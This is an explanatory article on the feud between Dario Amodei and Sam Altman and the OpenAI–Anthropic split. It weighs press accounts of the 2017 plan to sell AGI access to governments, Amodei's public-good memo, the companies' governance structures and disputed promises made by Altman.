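# The Amodei–Altman feud and the split between OpenAI and Anthropic

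## The people, the companies and the March 2026 report

OpenAI and Anthropic are rival artificial-intelligence companies based in San Francisco. Both build large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI's best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic's is Claude. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In the split, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021.

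Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have been on bad terms ever since, and early in 2026 it showed in public. Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking chatbot advertising, which OpenAI had just decided to introduce. On 19 February, at a summit in New Delhi, India's prime minister Narendra Modi had the technology executives on stage join hands, but Amodei and Altman refused to hold each other's (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On 27 March, The Wall Street Journal published Keach Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (the Journal report), which traced the quarrel back to 2016 and described what Amodei had recently been telling colleagues about his former employer.

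In March 2026 Hagey put the value of each company above $300 billion. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* describes it as the largest IPO ever. The shares closed that day just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the company's value at $1.3 trillion. OpenAI has been preparing its own IPO, but Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that Altman said on CNBC, after Anthropic's filing, that he did not want to rush it. For most of 2026, then, anything either man said about the other was also a comment on a competitor for investors.

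### Who they are

Dario Amodei was born in San Francisco in 1983, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. He earned a doctorate in biophysics, worked on AI at Google, and joined OpenAI in mid-2016, starting as a team lead on AI safety, according to Outlook Business' *From Colleagues to Combatants*. He became research director and then, at the end of 2019, vice president of research. He is now Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a history of the atomic bomb, according to the journalist Kevin Roose, whose book on the industry VandeHei (2026) condensed in *How to think about the AI gods*. Amodei has also likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, pressed for the bomb and later fought to restrain its use.

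Daniela Amodei, his sister, was a young executive at the payments company Stripe before she joined OpenAI in 2018. There she worked on engineering management and recruiting, and eventually co-led the project that built its language models. When the group decided to leave, she led the exit negotiations. She is now president of Anthropic, according to a photo caption in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The photo shows her at the opening bell with her brother and five other co-founders.

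Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and was among the first to take the dangers of AI seriously. He sat on OpenAI's board for part of this period, so the executives he helped oversee included his wife and his brother-in-law. He joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator when he helped found OpenAI. He took over leadership of the laboratory in 2018 and became its chief executive in 2019, a post he has held since, except for a few days in November 2023. VandeHei, summarizing Roose, credits Altman with an ability to sell anyone on anything and an unshakable belief that larger models will keep getting better.

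Greg Brockman, a programmer who had left both Harvard and MIT without a degree, was one of Stripe's earliest employees and knew Daniela Amodei from there. He co-founded OpenAI and ran its engineering as chief technology officer; a November 2026 caption on Fortune's *Anthropic* page calls him OpenAI's president. In the Journal report, Dario Amodei quarrelled with Brockman more often than with anyone else, including Altman. The two had begun as friends. In 2016 Brockman regularly visited the house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco that the Amodeis shared with Karnofsky. He later recruited Daniela.

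Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, was OpenAI's chief scientist and, in its first years, led the laboratory with Brockman. Elon Musk helped recruit him, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman sheds light on feud with Elon Musk* (2023). Sutskever took part in the board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

Musk co-founded OpenAI and was its main source of money until he left in early 2018. He heads SpaceX and Tesla, and has his own feud with Altman. The feud reached the courts and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*, had moved on to the stock market by July 2026.

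### AGI and the GPT models

Much of the argument among these people was about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which did not yet exist. The term means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it in more economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. There is no agreed test for either definition. Even so, in 2017 the founders treated AGI as close and valuable enough to argue over who should own it.

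GPT, the other technical name that matters, stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is a type of neural network. Pre-training means having it repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, laid the groundwork for the series. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, had 175 billion and could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

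Amodei and his team led the work on both. He had set out the reasoning in 2017 in a 26-page internal paper, "Big Blob of Compute", as 龙 relates in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese digest of Roose's reporting. He argued that machine intelligence is mostly a matter of scale. GPT-3 was strong evidence for this thesis, and its success made control of the language project, and credit for it, worth fighting over.

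### What the Journal reported

Hagey writes that in the months before her March 2026 report, Amodei likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies knowingly selling a harmful product. By her account, he also compared the court fight between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and called Brockman's $25 million gift to a pro-Trump super PAC "evil". A super PAC is a political committee that may spend without limit but may not give to candidates directly. Hagey also reports that Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a post on Slack, the workplace messaging service, after it took on classified work for the Pentagon while Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon. She writes that Anthropic's internal brand strategy was to be the "healthy alternative".

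Amodei's group left over safety, as its members have always maintained, and also over power and credit. The disputes included a scheme to sell AGI to governments, promises by Altman that Amodei thought incompatible, Brockman's exclusion from the language project, and the recognition Amodei felt he was denied. Hagey adds these motives to the one about safety and does not replace it, though someone who heard the story second-hand could easily think she did.

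The main dates are these:

- December 2015: Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others found OpenAI.
- Mid-2016: Dario Amodei joins.
- 2017: OpenAI dismisses between 10% and 20% of its staff of 60. Its leaders discuss the "Countries plan", a funding idea that involved governments paying for a claim on future AGI; OpenAI disputes this description.
- Early 2018: Musk leaves. OpenAI publishes its charter in April.
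- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- July 2019: Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion.
- November 2019: Altman emails the board about Amodei's promotion.
- Mid-2020: OpenAI announces GPT-3.
- Late 2020: Amodei and his colleagues leave.
- 2021: They found Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who is back within days.
- February 2026: The Super Bowl advertisements run, and the New Delhi summit takes place.
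- Early March 2026: Amodei's Slack post about OpenAI and the Pentagon leaks.
- 27 March 2026: The Journal publishes its account of the feud.
- April 2026: The New Yorker publishes an investigation of Altman.
- September 2026: The Atlantic prints an excerpt from Roose's book.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading.
- December 2026: The Amodeis still run Anthropic, and Altman and Brockman OpenAI.

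### Documents and memories

Hagey describes her sources only as current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. She attributes no scene to a named interviewee, and says many of the details are new. The article includes no comment from either company. The only denials it reports were made during the events it describes, such as when the Amodeis denied to Altman's face that they had been plotting against him.

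Altman told the board in a November 2019 email that Amodei would report directly to him and had agreed "not to denigrate" projects that others believed in. Hagey quotes from the email, so she either saw it or got the text from someone who had. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo dividing AI companies into market companies, which improve the world by selling products, and public-good companies, which do so through safety research and by addressing AGI's dangers and opportunities. Hagey gives the memo's argument and the proportions he favoured (75% public good, 25% market) but doesn't quote a full sentence, so readers have to trust her paraphrase.

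Of the three records, the 2026 Slack post is the best attested, because it was public before the Journal report came out. Mint's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei accuses Sam Altman of ‘gaslighting’* (2026) covered it on 5 March. The same day, Goldman (2026) wrote about the quarrel for Fortune in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, and Axios reported that Amodei had apologised for the leaked memo, which leaves little doubt that he wrote it. All three records come from a party to the dispute. They establish what Altman or Amodei wrote at the time, but not whether it was fair.

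Nearly everything else is recollection, some of it ten years old. This includes the 2016 conversation in the Delano Avenue house, the promises of 2018, the shouting match in a conference room in 2020 and Altman's visit to Amodei's home to ask him to stay. Only a handful of people were present at any of these, and perhaps only two at the last. Hagey also reports how people felt, describing Amodei as "horrified" by the layoffs and Radford as "mortified" at a staff meeting. Such details must come from the person concerned or from someone that person told, and readers can't tell which from the text. The peer reviews that the executives wrote about one another in March 2020 were documents, but the only words Hagey quotes in connection with them are Altman's verdict on Brockman's review of Daniela Amodei, "tough but fair".

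### The wording, and the copies

The tobacco comparison has reached more people than the original article. Many readers will have seen it in *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, a summary on the technology news site The Decoder. Both "antidote" and "tobacco industry" are The Decoder's wording, although the headline puts the second in quotation marks. The summary differs from the original in other ways too.

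| | Hagey | The Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the tobacco comparison | Amodei, to colleagues | People at Anthropic |
| Whom it was aimed at | OpenAI and other rivals | OpenAI |
| How Anthropic sees itself | "Healthy alternative" | "Healthier alternative"; "antidote" in the headline |
| Whom Amodei called "mendacious" | OpenAI | Altman |

In the original article, Hagey quotes the word "evil" but paraphrases Amodei's tobacco remark, so the article doesn't give his exact words. She also doesn't say whether he spoke or wrote it. She quotes the phrase "healthy alternative" without attributing it to anyone in particular, writing only that the strategy is "known internally" by that description. Hagey herself links the tobacco comparison to this strategy by calling it part of a brand strategy.

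Several outlets published the same text. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, carries it in full, and so does Dow Jones Newswires, whose copy has Hagey's byline and adds a contact address for a second Journal reporter, Berber Jin. The differences are matters of house style, so the copies count as one source.

The Indian newspaper Mint prints work by Journal reporters. On 11 March 2026, for example, its Mumbai edition ran *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*, by the Journal's Meghan Bobrowsky (2026). A Mint version of the feud story is therefore most likely a reprint too, though this is unconfirmed, and without interviews of its own it would not corroborate the original. Mint's item of 5 March is a different story, about the leaked post alone, and its headline ends with the word "Report", which usually means that a newspaper is relaying someone else's report.

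### The other accounts

Corroboration has to come from reporters who did their own interviews, and four longer works cover the same ground. Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, adds depth to her article but isn't independent corroboration, because she wrote both. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) calls the departure "The Divorce" and traces it to a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. An extract in The Atlantic drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*.

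According to StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, the New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz took 18 months and included at least a dozen interviews with Altman. Generative AI Newsletter's *The New Yorker Just Dropped a Bomb on Sam Altman* counts more than 100 interviews in all, and lists Sutskever's memos to the board and years of Dario Amodei's private notes among the investigation's sources. Some of what the investigation reports may come from those notes, so its agreement with Amodei's version of events may be weaker corroboration than it seems.

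Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* is the most recent of the four and draws on more than 150 interviews. He also obtained internal emails and chat logs, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). They include a December 2017 message in which Amodei objected to the Countries plan, so at least one of the early quarrels has a written record from the time as well as people's recollections. Roose's account, as 龙 reports it, also includes OpenAI's reply that it had never considered selling AGI to any country.

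## Disagreements of principle: whom to tell, whom to sell to, what kind of company to be

The future rivals' oldest disagreement, over what the builders of AI owed everyone else, dates from early 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old and Amodei still worked at Google. Later, at OpenAI, Amodei also fought its leaders over whether to take governments' money in return for a claim on AGI, and over how far a laboratory with a public mission should depend on sales. Both sides had real arguments, and ten years of later events tested some of their premises.

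### Whom to tell

Hagey describes a debate between Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky at the Delano Avenue house about the right way to build AI. Brockman argued that if AI might change everyone's life as much as all three thought, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the most bullish views of AI to the public. Amodei said it would be better to tell the government first about sensitive topics, such as how fast the field was moving.

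Hagey doesn't report their reasons, but two are plausible. Loudly warning that AGI is near attracts money and competitors, which can speed up its development. A government can also act on the news in ways that a private citizen can't, by funding research or writing rules. The obvious objection is that telling the government first can turn into telling only the government. Officials who learn a secret have reasons to keep it, and people can't object to a plan they have never heard of. Both sides were guessing what other people would do with the information, and in 2016 nobody had much evidence.

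Brockman came away believing that the other two didn't want the public to know what was happening at the frontier. That goes further than anything Hagey reports Amodei saying, since Amodei's remark was about the order in which people should be told. Years later, Brockman concluded that the exchange showed a core difference between the philosophies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

This was wrong as a prediction about Amodei. By 2025 he was publicly warning that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, attacking a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation in The New York Times, and calling for limits on chip exports to China. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who interviewed him that year, lists these examples in a profile for Big Technology. Amodei told him that as powerful systems came closer, he had wanted to say such things "more forcefully, more publicly". That fits his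 2016 position if it was about timing. It also fits the interests of a company that benefits from a reputation for candour, and the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

Amodei still favoured a role for government, but a different one. In June 2026 he published a policy framework in which the state would "have the power to block or deter deployment" of models it considered too risky. The New Republic mocked it as a plan to save everyone from the products that were making him rich. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for being slow. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in August Amodei used X, where he rarely posts, to defend his company's approach to regulation and to talking about risk.

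Anthropic has given investors a milder version of its warnings about AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the prospectus the company filed before selling shares only briefly mentions existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. He thinks the company plays down this danger a good deal to sound as normal as possible. A prospectus follows its own legal conventions, but investors also read it to learn what could go wrong.

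OpenAI has been informing the public about its AI since 2019. Amodei was research director that year when the laboratory released a small version of GPT-2 and announced that it was withholding the larger one for fear of fake news, impersonation and bulk harassment, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. People later learned more about what these models can do from ChatGPT than they could have from any statement. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas for superintelligence, AI that outperforms the smartest people. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that many readers wondered how far to trust the company's motives. The paper came out on the same day as The New Yorker's investigation of Altman.

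By September OpenAI was publicly urging restraint, which *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) treated as a plea for outside help. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) thought people should take such warnings seriously, but he called AI companies flawed messengers because critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking rules that suit them. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The most widely seen warning that week was a post on X, with 159 million views, in which Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced his resignation from Anthropic.

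Both companies also talk to government privately. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately preparing for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) also relays that the companies are hurrying to educate members of Congress, because they expect no regulation to pass until after the first disaster and want to shape what passes then. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and treat none as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. If the report is right, Brockman's company now does some of what he objected to in 2016, and Amodei speaks out in public about as much as Brockman could have asked.

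### Whom to sell to

The dispute of 2017 began with a shortage of money. According to its published history, OpenAI realised early that year that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power. In July, Sutskever wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, though he had reason to think the total needed would be less than $10 billion. Musk, the main donor, was leaving.

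Amodei had hired an ethics and policy adviser, Page Hedley, who gave the leadership a presentation on ethics that autumn. Hedley suggested that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, could coordinate the AI companies and eventually act as an intermediary between them and the US government, to bring about something like an international regime for advanced AI. The aim was to avoid an arms race like the nuclear one, according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. The suggestion gave Brockman the start of a fundraising idea, but accounts differ on what he then proposed.

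In Hagey's version, OpenAI would sell AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), so as not to destabilise the world order.

Roose, writing in The Atlantic six months after her, cited five sources for a plan to hold an auction. According to 龙's account of the article, the United States and other major powers would have bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI technology. 量子位, summarising the same article, writes that OpenAI's leaders first imagined an alliance of countries that would develop AGI together, share the proceeds and manage the risks. Later they considered having the United States, China and Russia put up money and compete for priority in using it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia* (2026) also describes the plan as being about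 access.

In the harshest account, from The New Yorker and quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI would enrich itself by playing world powers against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said on a podcast in 2024 that he had heard "from multiple people" about a plan to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments, according to Al-Sibai's *Puppet Masters*. This is hearsay, but he said it two years before the 2026 articles, so they can't have been his source.

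These versions are not quite consistent. Brockman's reported reason for choosing the Security Council powers was stability, and if all five received the same system on the same day, the balance among them might roughly hold. But an auction for priority would put the winner ahead of the others. Perhaps the proposal changed over the autumn, or the witnesses remember different meetings.

Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time and is now at Anthropic, described the scheme as "a prisoner’s dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", according to PC Gamer. To see the dilemma, suppose that two rival states can each pay OpenAI a price *c* for access, and that a state with access gains an advantage worth *g* at the expense of a rival without it.

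- If the rival refuses to pay, paying brings *g* − *c* and refusing brings nothing.
- If the rival pays, paying costs *c* and refusing costs *g*.

If *g* is larger than *c*, each state does better by paying, whatever the other does. So both pay and neither gets ahead. Each is poorer by *c* than if both had refused, and OpenAI collects 2*c*. The more a state fears being left behind, the more OpenAI can charge. Clark said that the scheme "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". In a consortium whose members all get the same access, no member has to fear another gaining an advantage, so this pressure disappears among them.

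Brockman and Sutskever argued for taking the money, according to 龙, who cites Roose. They reasoned that AGI matters so much for national security that governments will eventually take it away from private companies. Since OpenAI would have to hand it over anyway, it might as well be paid now and spend the money on development.

The first premise seems more plausible now than it may have in 2017. Early in 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to accept "all lawful use" of its models. Platformer reported that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law written to make factories produce munitions. The White House now also has a say over model releases, although no law gives it one. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, calling the result "an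 informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

But the auction doesn't follow from the premise. The American government is best placed to seize an American company's AGI, so it would have little reason to bid for it, and even less to let the company deliver it to Moscow or Beijing. Foreign bidders could also see that they were paying for a promise OpenAI might be unable to keep. A consortium with the American government as a founding member would avoid this problem, but OpenAI would then be negotiating a treaty rather than holding a sale. One person who heard the pitch told Roose that it sounded like a wild start-up plan whose last step was getting governments to pay the bill.

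Amodei thought selling AGI to rivals such as Russia and China was close to treason, according to Hagey, and he considered quitting. In December 2017 he emailed his objections to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. According to 龙, he wrote that the plan would worsen an arms race rather than reduce it, might lead to human-rights atrocities and would undermine the moral legitimacy of OpenAI, which should be optimising for the benefit of humanity. 量子位 reports that he also worried OpenAI would lose control over how governments with very different systems used AGI.

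The email is the best evidence in this dispute because Amodei wrote it at the time, three years before he had a rival company to promote. It shows he took the plan seriously enough to protest in writing to the people behind it, but it is still one opponent's description of the terms.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration and had never considered selling AGI to any country. OpenAI told The New Yorker that nobody had taken such a plan seriously and that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about encouraging cooperation between nations. The magazine, which had reviewed documents from the period, maintained that the plan was real. Read narrowly, the statement to The Atlantic is compatible with much of what Roose's sources describe, because selling priority access to AGI is not the same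 as selling AGI. The statement is much harder to reconcile with Hagey's scene, in which Brockman names the customers.

How much of Amodei's protest lands depends on which deal was on the table:

| Objection | Selling AGI itself | Selling early access | A consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| It feeds an arms race | Yes, unless the rivals all receive it together | Yes, since a head start is the product | Little among members, more with outsiders |
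| Governments may use it for atrocities | Yes, and OpenAI could not take it back | Yes, but OpenAI could cut off access | Yes, if abusive governments belong and the others cannot stop them |
| OpenAI can no longer claim to serve humanity | Yes | Yes | Only if members keep the benefits to themselves |
| It is close to treason | Yes, if adversaries can buy | Yes, if adversaries can bid | Hardly, if the United States joins and agrees the terms |

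His email is a very strong argument against an auction of early access, which is roughly what Roose and The New Yorker describe. It is a much weaker argument against the consortium OpenAI says it discussed, which resembles the proposal from Amodei's own adviser. So the disagreement about principle is mostly a disagreement about what Brockman proposed. Amodei did not object to involving governments as such, since a year earlier he had wanted to tell them first.

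OpenAI shelved the plan when Microsoft came in, according to 龙. But Microsoft's $1 billion arrived only in July 2019, and Hagey describes the idea as circulating only briefly, so it may have lapsed well before then. The two companies have since moved in directions that match their versions of the story. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic won't sell to companies based in China and supports export controls, which OpenAI has stopped supporting. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported that OpenAI called in June 2026 for an international organisation that could coordinate action between countries, including slowing frontier development. Hedley had suggested something quite similar in 2017.

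### 75% of what?

Amodei's 2020 memo classed OpenAI as a market company. The good-faith case for such a company is that people benefit from useful products, customers' money pays for the next model, and AGI, when it comes, reaches the public as another product they can buy.

Hagey summarizes Amodei's reply only briefly, but the name Amodei chose for the alternative suggests his reasoning. Economists call something a public good when nobody can be shut out of its benefits, so nobody has much reason to pay for it. Protection against an AI catastrophe fits that description, so a company that makes only what customers will buy will make too little of it. Amodei didn't want to give up selling altogether. His ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market, but Hagey doesn't say what these were percentages of, and the meaning of the proposal depends heavily on that.

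Revenue is the easiest to rule out. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If that were the 25%, the public-good side would have to take in $50.4 billion that quarter, and no donor gives on that scale. By revenue, Anthropic is almost purely a market company. 钛媒体 reports annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October and more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

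OpenAI also makes its money in the market, overwhelmingly from subscriptions and business customers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025.

The ratio more naturally refers to staff, especially since Amodei then set out in 2021 to found a laboratory of about 50 people. At that size, 37 or 38 people would work on safety and AGI's wider effects, and about a dozen would bring in money. Anthropic had about 160 employees in the summer of 2023 and thousands by late 2025.

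Even with a full list of their jobs, the count would be hard. Amodei's team at OpenAI helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method steers models away from harmful output and also makes chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so a researcher who works on it could be counted in either the 75% or the 25%.

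Most of the money goes to computing power. 钛媒体 puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at $895.4 billion, of which $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030. Mowshowitz, writing three weeks earlier, had put the total at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic spent three-quarters of the sum due by 2030, about $336 billion, on public-good work, it would have to pay for everything with revenue from services running on the remaining $112 billion or so of computing.

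Anthropic's present sales wouldn't cover these commitments. At $81 billion a year, it would take in about $338 billion between November 2026 and the end of 2030, which is $110 billion less than the commitments, and it would also have salaries to pay. It has enough cash to cover such a gap. Mowshowitz put the total at $131 billion in October, and the share sale has since added more. But investors supplied that cash because they expect sales to keep growing.

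OpenAI is in the same position. By late 2025 it had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, according to Fortune, many times its annual revenue at the time. It did once promise a share of its computing power for the public good. In 2023 it pledged a fifth of what it had secured so far to research on controlling superhuman AI.

The measure closest to the spirit of the memo is how often a company chooses safety when it conflicts with sales. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, published a list of nine ways in which he thought Anthropic had acted like an ordinary AI company. They included $500 billion of computing deals, a chip-design team, and a draft bill for Congress that would override parts of state law. Amodei replied with sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety (also nine items in Mowshowitz's summary), including strict filters against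 biological weapons and support for SB 53, California's AI safety law.

Counting nine items against nine gives a score of 50%. But Amodei called four of Calvin's nine items ordinary business, defended two as necessary, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. Counting only those three against the other side's nine gives exactly 75%. The match is a coincidence, and such a score means little because it depends on who draws up the list and gives a policy essay the same weight as half a trillion dollars.

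OpenAI could point to steps of its own. Kahn notes that it stopped training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and tightened security after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### Two public benefit corporations

Amodei's two categories don't correspond to a legal difference, because both firms are now public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must also weigh the interests of everyone whom the company's conduct materially affects.

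The law doesn't set how much weight a board must give the public purpose. A board could give it 75% or 5%, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the result.

Who chooses the directors therefore matters more than the label. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. A single special share gives the seven co-founders collectively 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the terms as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely, since they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body.

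OpenAI started as a nonprofit, added a profit-making arm with capped returns in 2019, and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and held about 26% of its shares after the change. Measured by ownership, the split between public good and market was almost the reverse of Amodei's ratio.

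Anthropic scores lower on the same measure. It recently gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, worth about $63.5 billion at the close of the first day's trading. The New Republic put OpenAI's value at $862 billion in June 2026, and if the foundation still owned 26% of the company, its stake was worth about $224 billion. These figures are some evidence against the idea that Anthropic is the more charitable of the two by structure, though they don't show who would prevail in a boardroom dispute.

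### Selling at the frontier

Amodei now defends all this selling himself, on the grounds that a safety company that isn't at the frontier doesn't matter. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, sets out the thesis behind the company's founding. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful laboratories reach the frontier, so they have to stay there, where they can compete on safety and pull their rivals upward in a "race to the top". In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that this works far better when the company doing it is at the frontier, and that he had learned the lesson repeatedly. Only customers and hopeful investors will cover the cost of staying at the frontier, so a company that wants this influence has to sell.

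The premise about cost is solid. The founders guessed in 2021 that building AGI would take around $10 billion, and Anthropic's computing commitments up to 2030 alone are about 45 times that. A 50-person laboratory funded mostly by donations would have had no frontier model to set an example with. Anthropic has also done well as a business. In late 2025 it projected that it would break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI, according to Fortune. In the first half of 2026 it already took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, by Mowshowitz's count.

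The premise about influence is weaker. Dubach thinks the race to the top conflicts with the company Anthropic has become, and one item on Calvin's list shows why. The latest version of Anthropic's safety framework drops the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risks are under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, but a company that keeps only the promises its rivals also keep no longer pushes them to raise their standards.

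The argument can also justify any sale or chip order that keeps the company at the frontier. If safety work counts only there, each one serves the public good, and the 25% limit has no force. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus already goes far in this direction. He reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if that fails.

Altman could defend OpenAI in almost the same words, since his company also says it sells products to pay for a mission on humanity's behalf. The memo relied on a distinction between selling as a means and selling as an end, which neither company's accounts show. The closest evidence is money a company has turned down, which is presumably why Amodei answered Calvin by listing things that had cost Anthropic business.

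## Trust: the promises said to have been broken

By 2020 Amodei had concluded that Altman did not mean what he said. Put exactly, the charge is that over two or three years Altman repeatedly told colleagues things that were untrue, or gave them commitments he did not keep, and that some of these concerned safety. It covers four kinds of conduct, which differ in how bad they are and in what it takes to prove them:

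- **Lying** is saying something one believes to be false so that the listener will believe it. To prove it, one needs evidence of what the speaker believed at the time.
- **Misleading by omission** is keeping back a fact that one knows the listener would want, so that he draws the wrong conclusion. Every word spoken may be true.
- **Making promises that conflict** is giving two people one's word in such a way that keeping one promise breaks the other. The two promises are proof enough, whatever the speaker intended.
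- **Changing one's mind** is promising sincerely and later deciding otherwise. How serious this is depends on whether the other person hears of it in time, and on what he has already given in return.

An episode can move from one head to another as details come in, and most of the details here come from Amodei's side.

### Who could fire whom

When Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Hagey writes that Amodei would stay only if Altman promised that those two wouldn't be in charge, and Altman promised. Soon afterwards, in a meeting about the reporting structure, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told the two of them they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

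The New Yorker presents this second promise as half of a secret bargain, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Altman would get the title of chief executive in exchange for agreeing to resign if the other two thought it necessary. All three men confirmed the pact to the magazine. Altman disputed that it was a trade and said he took the job only because he was asked to. Brockman called it informal. He said that Altman volunteered to "step down if we ever both asked him to", that the other two objected, and that Altman's motive was "purely altruistic".

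The two promises are compatible as worded, but they conflict in purpose. A board can dismiss a chief executive without running the company, and Brockman and Sutskever could have held the same power over Altman without managing anyone. But Amodei had sought the promise made to him so that the two of them would not have the final say, and Altman gave it to them by agreeing to resign at their request. The episode therefore belongs under conflicting promises, and it is also an omission, because Amodei had made his staying depend on this point and learned of the other promise only when Brockman happened to mention it.

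Brockman's reply makes the offence less serious. Only OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman, and the offer applied only if both men asked. In November 2023, the one time it might have mattered, Sutskever wanted Altman out and Brockman resigned in protest over the dismissal. Still, according to The New Yorker, the board was alarmed to learn that its chief executive had in effect appointed his own shadow board.

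### The Microsoft deal

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an unusual promise, the merge-and-assist clause. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The clause is meant to remove the danger of a race, in which closely matched laboratories have reason to skimp on safety.

A year later Microsoft was negotiating to invest $1 billion. The most likely way for OpenAI to help a rival would be to merge with it or let it buy OpenAI, so an investor who could veto mergers could also stop OpenAI from keeping its promise. Amodei wanted to rule this out. The published accounts agree that he failed and that he blamed Altman, but they differ on what Altman told him.

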